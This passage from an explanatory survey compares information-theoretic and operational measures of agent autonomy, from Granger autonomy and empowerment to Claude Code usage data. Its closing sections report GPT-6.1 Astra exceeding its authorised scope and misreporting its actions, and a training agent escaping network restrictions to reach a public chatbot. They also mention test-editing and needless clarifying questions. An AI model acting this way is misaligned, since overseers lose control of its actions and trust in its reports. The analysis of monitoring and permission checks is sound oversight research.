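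Unlike A₀ and NTIC, bipredictability requires only observations and actions, so a running agent could calculate its own. Hafez and colleagues instead use a separate module, which they propose could filter the agent's observations or dampen its actions when the signals deviate. This would add a response to the detection, as in the metacognitive loop, but they did not specify a rule for choosing the response or test this part of the design. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), describes the signal as a prerequisite for adaptation.

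## Granger autonomy, integrated information and empowerment

Granger autonomy is almost twenty years older than bipredictability and, like it, needs only a log that a running agent could keep. It is based on Granger causality, a statistical test from economics. If past rainfall improves a forecast of a river's level beyond what the river's own past levels provide, then rainfall "Granger-causes" the river's level. In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, Seth (2007) reversed the test to measure how much a variable's own past improves the prediction of its future beyond what the environment's past provides.

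### Granger autonomy

The calculation fits two linear regressions to the same data. One predicts the variable X from past values of the environment, Z. The other uses past values of both X and Z. Granger autonomy, or G-autonomy, compares the variance of their errors:

G-autonomy = ln (error variance using Z / error variance using X and Z)

If X's own past adds nothing, the two variances are equal and the score is 0.

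Vančo (2012), in *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*, tried out Granger methods on six artificial signals, and two of them make a convenient example:

x₁(t) = 0.5025 x₁(t − 1) + 0.25 x₁(t − 3) + noise

x₂(t) = 0.35 x₁(t − 2) + noise

The noise has a variance of 1 in both. Suppose x₂ is the only environment of x₁. Predicting x₁ from the last five values of x₂ leaves an error variance of about 1.61, and adding x₁'s own past lowers it to 1, so the G-autonomy of x₁ is ln 1.61 = 0.48. The past of x₁ already provides everything predictable about x₂, so adding x₂'s own past leaves the error variance at 1, and the G-autonomy of x₂ is 0.

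A high score doesn't mean that the environment has little influence. Another of Vančo's signals keeps 95% of its last value at each step, so its own past helps greatly in predicting it. But it also depends on two of the other signals, and Vančo found a significant influence from both.

G-autonomy is closely related to A₀. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) show in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* that, for normally distributed data, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding information flow. By the same algebra, G-autonomy is twice the information that a variable's own past adds once the environment's past is known. The score of 0.48 therefore corresponds to about 0.35 bits.

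The regressions need far less data than counting states does. For the earlier agent with ten bits of memory and ten bits of observation, counting involved more than a billion combinations, while a regression on one past time step has 20 inputs for each of the ten memory bits, or 200 coefficients. The regressions need less data because they assume that all relationships are linear, which isn't true of some agents. The one-bit exclusive-or agent has an A₀ of 1 bit but a G-autonomy of 0, because neither its own state nor its input has any linear relationship with its next state. The one-bit clock has the opposite problem, an infinite score, because its own past predicts it perfectly and the formula divides by an error variance of zero.

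Like the earlier measures, G-autonomy depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Barrett and colleagues give the example of duplicating a G-autonomous variable. If the copy counts as part of the environment, the original no longer appears autonomous, because the copy's past predicts it just as well as its own past does. Their version of the formula can also score a group of variables together, and the original and its copy remain jointly autonomous.

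Seth applied the measure to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation raised G-autonomy, a result he also reports in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). In the food-collecting agent that Ingel and colleagues trained, by contrast, A₀ and A* fell as the policy improved. Adapting to a task can evidently move such scores in either direction. A rise with adaptation also doesn't show that a system tolerates perturbation. For example, a predator that evolved a fixed hunting routine would become easier to predict from its own past but might starve if its prey changed their habits.

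Of the measures in this section, G-autonomy is the easiest for an agent to compute about itself. The agent could use its sensor readings in place of the environment's true state, with the same risk of error as for A₀, and update the regressions as it ran. But the standard method assumes that the data are stationary, with averages and variances that stay the same over time, and both perturbations and learning break this assumption. Vančo used 2,500 observations of each signal. At one reading per second, a window of that length would cover the last 42 minutes, and for most of the 42 minutes after a perturbation the agent would be mixing old behaviour with new. The regression errors would be more useful as an alarm, since they can jump at the first step after a change.

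### Why observation and intervention can disagree

G-autonomy uses recorded activity, so it can describe only what the agent did. Causal measures, such as the causal version of A*, require the researcher to set the agent's internal state and record what follows.

The two methods can give different answers for two reasons. One, familiar from the follower and the timekeeper, is that recorded states don't show what drives the agent. The other is that an agent in normal operation may never visit some of its possible states. Effective information addresses both. It is the same formula as A*, but the researcher sets the agent to every possible state equally often:

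EI = I(S′; S), with every state S equally likely

Suppose two robots each have four internal states. In normal work both alternate between states 1 and 2, so A* is 1 bit for both. An engineer then tests each robot by putting it into state 3 or state 4, neither of which it has entered before. The first robot moves from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2, then resumes normal work. The second stays in whichever state it was put in. Observing their normal work could not have shown that only the first robot recovers from this intervention.

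But the first robot, which recovers, gets the lower score. Its next state is always 1 or 2, with equal probability, so its effective information is 1 bit. The second robot's next state can be any of the four, so it scores 2 bits. Recovery lowers the score because a disturbed state and a normal one lead to the same next state, which then gives less information about where the robot started. The list of transitions is more useful than the score for judging perturbation tolerance.

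### Integrated information

Integrated information, written Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. Researchers on autonomy use it to ask whether a system forms a single whole. The calculation starts from a table of the probabilities with which each state of the system leads to each other state. For every group of units in its current state, it works out how far the group constrains the system's previous and next states. It then cuts the group's connections in two and measures how much of the constraint disappears, keeping the result for the least damaging cut. A last step does the same for the whole system:

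Φ = min D(C, C_cut)

C is the complete set of constraints, C_cut is what remains of it after a cut, D is a distance between the two, and the minimum is over all possible cuts.

Φ can be 0 even when effective information is not. For example, two one-bit clocks running side by side, treated as one agent, have an effective information of 2 bits, because each of their four joint states leads to a different one. Their Φ is 0 because separating them changes nothing. Φ is also 0 for any feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, however well the network performs. A robot could use such a network to follow a line on the floor by a fixed rule and still tolerate worn wheels.

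The amount of computation rises steeply with network size. Ten binary units have 1,024 joint states and 1,023 groups, and for each group the calculation must cover many possible sets of affected units and many cuts. A software agent with access to its own program could run the interventions on a copy of itself to avoid overwriting its working memory, but its network would still have to be far smaller than those in current use.

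### Ninety-seven automata on the same paths

In 2021 Albantakis compared these and other measures on small automata that had evolved to follow a path. Each had up to four internal units, four or five sensors and three motor outputs, and its units were simple logic gates. Evolution determined what each gate did and how the gates connected, so automata that performed similarly well could have very different structures.

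Symbols along the path indicated left and right turns. In the easiest of three versions, the meaning of each symbol never changed. In the other two, which used two and four symbols, the meanings changed randomly from trial to trial, so it helped to find out and remember which symbol meant left. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each version and compared only the agents that completed every path. There were 50 in the easiest version, 31 in the two-symbol version and 16 in the four-symbol version.

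When A₀, an observed measure, was extended to the last four sensor readings, it was close to 0 bits in the easiest version of the task and about 1 bit in the other two. Albantakis thinks this bit is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean. The measure hardly varied between agents within each version, but its causal counterpart, which uses interventions, varied considerably among agents that did the same task equally well.

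| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Causal A and effective information | 0.93 |
| Observed A and observed A* | 0.85 |
| Observed A* and effective information | 0.78 |
| Observed A and causal A | 0.70 |

The highest correlation is unsurprising because the two formulas would be identical if causal A used only one past sensor reading. The other correlations probably result largely from the difference between tasks with and without memory, since observed A hardly varied within a task.

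Φ had no clear relationship with NTIC or with the information flow from the environment, although all three are meant to measure how closed off a system is from its surroundings. Another causal measure, the share of the motors' direct causes that lay in the internal units, did not correlate with any other measure of autonomy. In all three versions, some successful agents had internal units that formed no loops with one another, and therefore had a Φ of 0.

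Albantakis concludes that two agents that behave identically may differ widely in autonomy because of their internal structure, and that there is little reason to prefer observed measures to causal ones for systems whose mechanism is fully known. The results support the first claim only if one already accepts that the causal measures capture autonomy. They do show that observed A reflects the task more than the agent. It gives every successful agent in a task nearly the same score, so it can't predict which of them will cope with a perturbation. The causal measures vary among these agents, so they could in principle predict this, but the study didn't test whether they do. The only new situations were two unfamiliar paths, and all 97 agents completed them, so there were no failures to predict.

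Albantakis also measured something closer to perturbation tolerance, which was how many steps the agents took to settle into a steady state when their sensor inputs were held constant. This is a kind of recovery time, but for the agent's internal activity rather than its performance. Agents from the two harder versions took longer to settle. That may be a side effect of having a memory, since an agent that immediately forgot every disturbance could not remember the meaning of a symbol either.

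Two of the 16 successful agents in the four-symbol version had no working sensor for the symbols and found their way round the corners without them, so false symbols could not have misled these two. An engineer would discover this by checking which sensors the agents used, without calculating any of the measures.

### A boundary that moves

Φ can also help to identify the boundary between an agent and its environment. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia start with a system of three units, a sensor, a motor and an environment, each either +1 or −1. The environment influences the sensor, the sensor influences the motor, and the motor influences the environment. The motor also influences the sensor directly, through a feedback connection of strength J.

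At each step, the chance that the sensor becomes +1 is

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ʰ)

Here h is the environment's value, plus J times the motor's value, plus a quarter of the sensor's last value. Suppose the sensor and motor are both at +1. With J at 0, the sensor has a 92% chance of being at +1 next if the environment is at +1, and an 18% chance if the environment is at −1, so it mostly follows the environment. With J at 3, the chance is above 98% in both cases, so the agent can barely sense the environment.

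Aguilera and colleagues calculated Φ for the agent alone and for the agent together with its environment. When J was low, the combined system had the higher value, and when J was high, the agent did. Around J = 1.1 the lead passed back and forth from one moment to the next. They interpret this as an agent that repeatedly connects to its environment and disconnects from it, and propose to measure agency by the amount of switching:

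agency = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

ΔΦ is the agent's Φ minus the combined system's Φ. If ΔΦ is always 0.1, agency is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If ΔΦ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, agency is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

They then evolved agents of the same design to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, with the light switching squares at random about once every 32 steps. They did this for 36 strengths of the connections between agent and environment, and examined the 20 best agents at each. At most strengths, most of these agents had an agency of 0. The main exception was a strength of about 1, where most scored above 0. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the sensor's signal at this strength is just strong enough to be useful, but so noisy that the agent has to combine it with information it already has.

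A light that changes sides is a small, familiar perturbation, and most of the best agents dealt with it without any of the proposed agency. In the three-unit model, the score is above zero only when J, the strength of one connection, is within a narrow range. If wear changed J moderately, the agent's agency would disappear, regardless of its performance. A running agent would find this measure particularly hard to compute for itself, because it would need the environment's transition probabilities as well as its own, and would have to recalculate Φ for both systems at every step.

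### Empowerment

None of the measures so far asks what an agent can do to its surroundings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. Albantakis describes it as the channel capacity between the two, which is the largest amount of information that the actions could pass on to the later sensor readings:

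empowerment = max I(A; O′)

A is the action, O′ is a later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's possible actions. The result therefore depends on what the agent could do from its current situation rather than what it usually does.

Suppose a meal robot can move in four directions. In an open hall, each move leads to a different view, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a narrow corridor, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the view unchanged, so the three possible outcomes give an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the robot is wedged in a doorway and no move changes the view, its empowerment is 0. The vehicle at the fence would have had an empowerment close to 0 if it was unable to reverse.

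Faults in the agent also lower its empowerment. An agent that can switch a lamp on or off and can see the lamp has an empowerment of 1 bit. If its sensor begins to give the wrong reading one time in ten, its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, because the agent can no longer reliably see the result of its action.

Empowerment is very different from being shielded from the environment. The one-bit clock has the highest possible A₀, but its empowerment is 0 because nothing it does affects anything it senses. An agent whose memory copies the lamp has an A₀ of 0, but its empowerment is 1 bit if it also controls the switch. An agent must be open to its environment to have any empowerment, so blindfolding it would reduce its empowerment to 0.

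Empowerment looks promising as a warning signal because it falls when an agent is stuck, its motors fail or its sensors become unreliable. But it would miss other perturbations, such as a change in rewards. If the rewards on the 8 by 8 grid change from [25, 5] to [5, 25], every move still leads to the same square, so empowerment stays the same while the learner's performance collapses.

An agent can calculate its empowerment without knowing the environment's true state, but it needs a model of what it would observe after each action. The computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. On an open grid, ten moves in four directions make more than a million sequences, although they end on only 121 squares. The greater problem for self-monitoring is that a perturbation can make the model wrong. A vehicle that calculated its empowerment from an old model would get a high value even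 while its wheels spun against a fence. It would have to compare the model's predictions with its observations, and the prediction error would reveal the problem before the empowerment value did.

The failure detector by Yang and colleagues does not need the model because it uses the actions the robot actually takes. Its signal links these actions to changes in the robot's state, and it weakened after failed grasps. This signal is closely related to empowerment, but it omits the maximization.

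| Proxy | What it measures | What it takes to compute | Evidence on perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-autonomy | How much a variable's own past improves its prediction beyond the environment's past | Two linear regressions on a long, stationary log, which a running agent could manage | Seth's result concerns adaptation, not recovery |
| Effective information | How far the agent's state determines its next state when all states are equally likely | A trial from every internal state, or a full table of transitions; an agent would need a copy of itself | Albantakis tried only two new paths, and every agent completed them |
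| Integrated information, Φ | How much a system loses through the least damaging cut | A full table of transitions and a search through groups and cuts, practical only for very small networks | The same two paths |
| Agency score of Aguilera and colleagues | How much the lead in Φ switches between the agent and the agent with its environment | Φ for both systems at every step, including the environment's transition probabilities | A light that changed sides, which most of the best agents handled with a score of 0 |
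| Empowerment | The most information that actions could pass on to later observations | An accurate model of what each action leads to, and a search that grows with the number of steps ahead | Indirect: a related signal weakened after failed grasps in the tests by Yang and colleagues |

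## Autonomy measured by tasks, uncertainty and human involvement

A hospital that leaves a meal robot alone overnight wants to know whether the meals will arrive and how often somebody will have to help. The information measures can't show either, because their formulas include neither a task nor a helper. Operational autonomy involves both, and it is a common meaning of "autonomy" in current work on AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance.

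### Goals and uncertainties

The control engineer Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, proposes a formula for operational autonomy. On his definition, a system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all those goals despite all those uncertainties, without outside intervention. An airport train and a city car both carry passengers, but the train runs on a protected track, while the car has to cope with pedestrians, other drivers and the weather. The car therefore needs more autonomy for much the same goal. The level of autonomy is

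L = M_G × M_U

M_G measures the goals and should reflect their number, importance and complexity. M_U measures the uncertainties under which the system achieves them. Antsaklis suggests entropy for M_U but gives no procedure for calculating M_G from a list of goals.

He also writes the formula as performance × robustness. Tolerance of perturbations is then one of autonomy's two factors, so testing whether autonomy predicts tolerance would be circular. Suppose three robots have the same goals, with an M_G of 5, and cope with uncertainties that score 2, 4 and 8. Their autonomy levels are 10, 20 and 40. The correlation between autonomy and robustness is exactly 1, as it would be for any robots with the same goals but different robustness. If the goals differed too, the correlation could be lower, but autonomy would still be calculated partly from robustness. The informational measures avoid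 this problem because they don't include performance.

The definition covers both invariance and recovery, depending on how the goal is worded. A robot that slows down for three hours after a power failure misses a goal of ten meals every hour but may still meet a goal of 200 meals a day.

Antsaklis's definition of autonomy deliberately leaves out how a system copes. A robot that tolerates rough floors because it has large wheels gets the same score as one that detects slipping and adjusts. Autonomy under this definition therefore does not require self-monitoring. His own design for an autonomous spacecraft does include it, since the controller has to detect and identify failures before it can design a new way of steering. He remarks that developers of self-driving cars were not addressing this at the time.

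A second version of the formula uses outside help. Antsaklis assumes that the measure of necessary interventions, M_I, is the inverse of M_U, which gives

L = M_G / M_I

For example, a simple thermostat needs people to change its setting when they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat with occupancy sensors keeps them just as comfortable with fewer interventions, so it has a higher level of autonomy.

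Antsaklis applies both versions to the SAE scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5 (full autonomy). He sets M_G at 10 throughout and tries two ways of assigning the other numbers.

| SAE level | M_U | L = 10 × M_U | M_I, assigned separately | L = 10 / M_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
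| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A level 4 car scores 80 in one column and 5 in the other, so it is either close to full autonomy or barely more autonomous than a car with none. The cars rank in the same order in both columns, but the SAE scale already gave that order. The separately assigned values also violate the assumption that M_I is the inverse of M_U. At level 3, for example, their product is 24 instead of 1.

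### A degree of autonomy with an alarm

Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, replace the general scores with measurements. They list the capabilities that a task requires, and for each one a manufacturer or regulator sets a required precision and a required response time. Two ratios compare these with the robot's actual performance:

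reliability = required variance of the error / actual variance of the error

responsiveness = required response time / actual response time

Either ratio counts as 0 if it is below 1. A robot has level 4 autonomy if it meets all its requirements in every region where it operates. At level 3 it is fast enough only in some regions, at level 2 it is precise enough only in some, and at level 1 both limits apply. Any robot that people supervise or control is at level 0.

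The degree of autonomy describes how far the robot exceeds its requirements. For n capabilities it is

degree = n² / Σ (1 / (reliability × responsiveness))

where the sum runs over the capabilities. A robot that only just meets every requirement has a degree of n.

Gyagenda and Roth apply this to two made-up vehicles in a world with only motorways and built-up areas. They divide driving into seven capabilities. The table gives the largest acceptable error and each vehicle's own error bound, except in the last two rows, which give success rates.

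| Capability | Motorway limit | Built-up limit | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 1.40 m | 0.29 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m |
| Position across the road | 0.57 m | 0.29 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Heading | 1.5° | 0.5° | 1.0° | 0.3° |
| Forward speed | 4.1 km/h | 3.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h |
| Sideways speed | 1.0 km/h | 1.4 km/h | 0.7 km/h | 1.0 km/h |
| Object detection | 95% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
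| Local path planning | 95% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

Both vehicles are fast enough everywhere. Neither vehicle A's position nor its heading is precise enough for built-up areas, so A is at level 2, while vehicle B is at level 4. But on the motorway A has the higher degree of autonomy, 27.5 against 23.5, although B's position along the road is nearly seven times as precise.

The reason is B's sideways speed, which only just meets the motorway limit. With a reliability of 1 and a responsiveness of 1.07, this capability contributes 0.94 of the total of 2.09 for all seven capabilities. If B controlled its sideways speed as well as A does, its degree would rise to 30.4. Gyagenda and Roth consider the limited influence of outliers on the degree an advantage. An exceptionally good capability does have limited influence, but a weak one can dominate the result, which may be appropriate for safety.

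The framework can also run online, as a monitor of the robot's integrity. The robot estimates the spread of its own error for each capability while it works. The monitor multiplies the estimated spread and the required spread by 5.73, which for normally distributed errors leaves about one case in 100 million outside the bound. It raises an alarm when

largest acceptable error / estimated error bound < 1

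On the motorway, the limit of 0.57 m for position across the road corresponds to a spread of 9.9 cm. Vehicle A normally has a spread of 5.2 cm. If rain on a camera raised its estimated spread to 11 cm, the error bound would be 0.63 m and the ratio 0.90, so the alarm would go off. This would happen even if the vehicle's estimated position were exactly right, because a vehicle usually can't observe its true error and can only estimate how large it might be.

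The alarm therefore depends on how accurately the vehicle estimates its uncertainty. If the vehicle is 80 cm out of position but still estimates a spread of 5 cm, the alarm does not go off. Gyagenda and Roth acknowledge that estimators can be overconfident, and recommend redundancy and a limit on how often the monitor may miss a fault. They also assume that response times stay constant, so an overheating processor that slowed the vehicle's reactions would not cause an alarm either.

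This comes close to an agent tracking its own autonomy, but the vehicle tracks only whether its estimated precision still meets a requirement set by someone else. If vehicle A left the motorway, three of its ratios would fall below 1 as soon as the limits for built-up areas applied, although the vehicle itself had not changed. If it knew which limits were in force, it could detect that it was no longer fit to drive alone there and raise an alarm, which could trigger a fail-safe mode or a request for supervision. The monitor covers the note step of the metacognitive loop and leaves most of the rest to other parts of the system. Gyagenda and Roth calculated the scores from invented specifications and did not test the alarm on a moving vehicle.

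Their other case study is DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which robots had 60 minutes to find objects underground and report their positions to within 5 metres. Gyagenda and Roth searched the rules for requirements rather than scoring any robots, and found few, such as a new map at least every ten seconds. The rules also allowed five false reports, which in the physical competition gives a variance of 0.099, corresponding to about eight correct reports in nine. The rules let teams set their own requirements for motion planning, path tracking and most other capabilities, so nobody could calculate an entrant's degree of autonomy from the rules alone. A robot also couldn't check its reports against an object's true position, because finding that position was the task.

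### Proxies for outside observers

Counting human interventions is simpler. California's motor vehicle department uses the disengagement rate of self-driving cars, which is based on how often the system hands over control or a person takes it. Gyagenda and Roth object that a company can lower the rate by choosing easy routes, quiet times of day and good weather. In Antsaklis's terms, the company reduces interventions by reducing uncertainties, and the car's autonomy stays the same.

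In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes a way to measure a system's autonomy without knowing anything about its design or goals. He points out that a system's autonomy in operation may be higher or lower than its designers stated, and that neither is desirable. The observer records the system's actions as a string and compares it with a string of the actions a person would take. The score is the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other, and a larger distance means more autonomy.

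Suppose a person would drive forward, turn left, drive forward and turn right. A vehicle that does the same has a distance of 0, which puts it at level 1 of 5. A faulty vehicle that turns right, drives forward, turns left and drives forward has a distance of 2, which puts it at level 2, because moving the right turn from the end to the beginning takes one deletion and one insertion. The measure therefore gives a higher level to behaviour that differs more from a person's, whether or not anyone is controlling the vehicle. Pittman presents it as a theoretical proposal and has not tested it.

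An agent's code can show what it may do without asking a person. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspect orchestration code, the software that connects a language model to its tools and to other agents. They score impact by the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. They score oversight by how the code coordinates the agents, when it consults a person, and how well people can see what is happening. In AutoGen, the open-source framework they studied, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only at the end, or never. An inspector can read this setting without running the agent, which is cheaper and safer than a live test.

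Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted a user. Five did both and also had unrestricted access to the internet and the local machine. The researchers agreed substantially overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But kappa was only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers add their own tools. Even a clear setting can mislead, because an agent that consistently consults its user may direct several others that never do.

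*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, who may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but does not take over |
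| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. This contradicts Antsaklis's assumption that the more uncertainty a system can handle, the fewer interventions it needs. If a hospital has a nurse approve every delivery a robot makes, the number of interventions reflects the hospital's caution, not how well the robot would cope alone.

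They propose that an independent body issue each agent a certificate with the highest level at which it may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, because either could change how the agent behaves. They suggest finding an agent's level by running it on test tasks without help, then adding more help in each round until it passes. This method fits poorly with their definition, because how much help an agent needs to pass depends on its capability. An agent designed for level 3 could be rated at level 5 if it passed alone, and a poor agent designed to work alone could be rated far lower.

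### Autonomy granted and autonomy exercised

The settings in the code and the level on a certificate describe the autonomy that people grant an agent, meaning what it is allowed to do without asking. The autonomy it exercises, meaning what it actually does without asking, can be less or more than that.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how much autonomy users give Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and how often they interrupt it. By default, users approve each of its actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or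 is interrupted. People who grant more autonomy seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks greater capability does not fully explain it. Duration is also a weak proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time and a stuck agent can have a very long turn. Anthropic attributed 17% of user interruptions to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much.

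Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If we use the success rate for M_G and the average number of interventions for M_I, Antsaklis's level of autonomy rose by a factor of 3.3. This is only a rough illustration, because the intervention average covers all sessions and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

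Claude Code often uses less autonomy than it has. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Checking this would require comparing when the agent asked with when it should have asked, not just counting its questions.

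Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It relies partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that one of Anthropic's models could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, this estimate is not directly comparable with its own measure of autonomy in use, because the five hours are the time a person would need rather than the time the model runs, and the tests have no real consequences. Anthropic's data also come from only one company's models, and Claude classified the data.

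In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company's own testing showed that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

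The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to the article, Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. These press accounts are based on an interview and give no figure for how often the model exceeded its scope.

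The case exposes a gap in Antsaklis's formula. An agent that pushes past obstacles and stops asking for permission achieves more goals with fewer interventions, so L rises. L would fall only if staying within scope were itself one of the goals.

### How an agent could detect a breach

An agent needs a record of what it may do, and a way to compare its actions with that record, to notice that it has exceeded its authority. Most of these proxies lack one or the other. An agent could time its turns and check in with its user every half hour, but a breach can happen well before the first check-in. Pittman's edit distance compares an agent with a person, whose permissions may differ from the agent's. The integrity alarm compares the robot with an external limit, so it can detect a breach when the limit is a number, such as the precision required in a built-up area. It is less suited to OpenAI's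 problem, which involved permissions, because permissions are rarely numbers.

The settings that Cihon and colleagues inspect are more promising. Suppose a programming agent is allowed to edit the files in one project and run its tests. A short program could check whether each action is permitted before the agent takes it, and stop the agent if it tries to install software from the internet. The check works like an expectation in the metacognitive loop, with the permission as the expected value. It can't detect when the agent uses a permitted tool for an unintended purpose, such as editing the tests so that faulty code passes.

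A level of autonomy is harder to check in this way. An agent at level 4 must seek approval for consequential actions, so it has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question. Agents are often poor at judging whether they have succeeded at a task, so there is little reason to assume, without testing, that they will be good at recognising consequential actions.

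Asking whenever in doubt also has a drawback. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions need approval. If it asks about 9 of those and 90 harmless ones, only 1 in 11 of its questions is necessary, and the user may start approving every request without reading it. Feng and colleagues warn about this rubber-stamping. People can also be unsure of their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

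The agent's account of its actions may also be wrong, as it sometimes was with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the record should come from the tools and the network. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, involving a different model, shows how such external monitoring can work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent had evidence of the breach before anyone else did, because a reply from a public chatbot is an obvious anomaly for an agent that is meant to be offline. But detecting the breach would have saved time only if the agent had then stopped.
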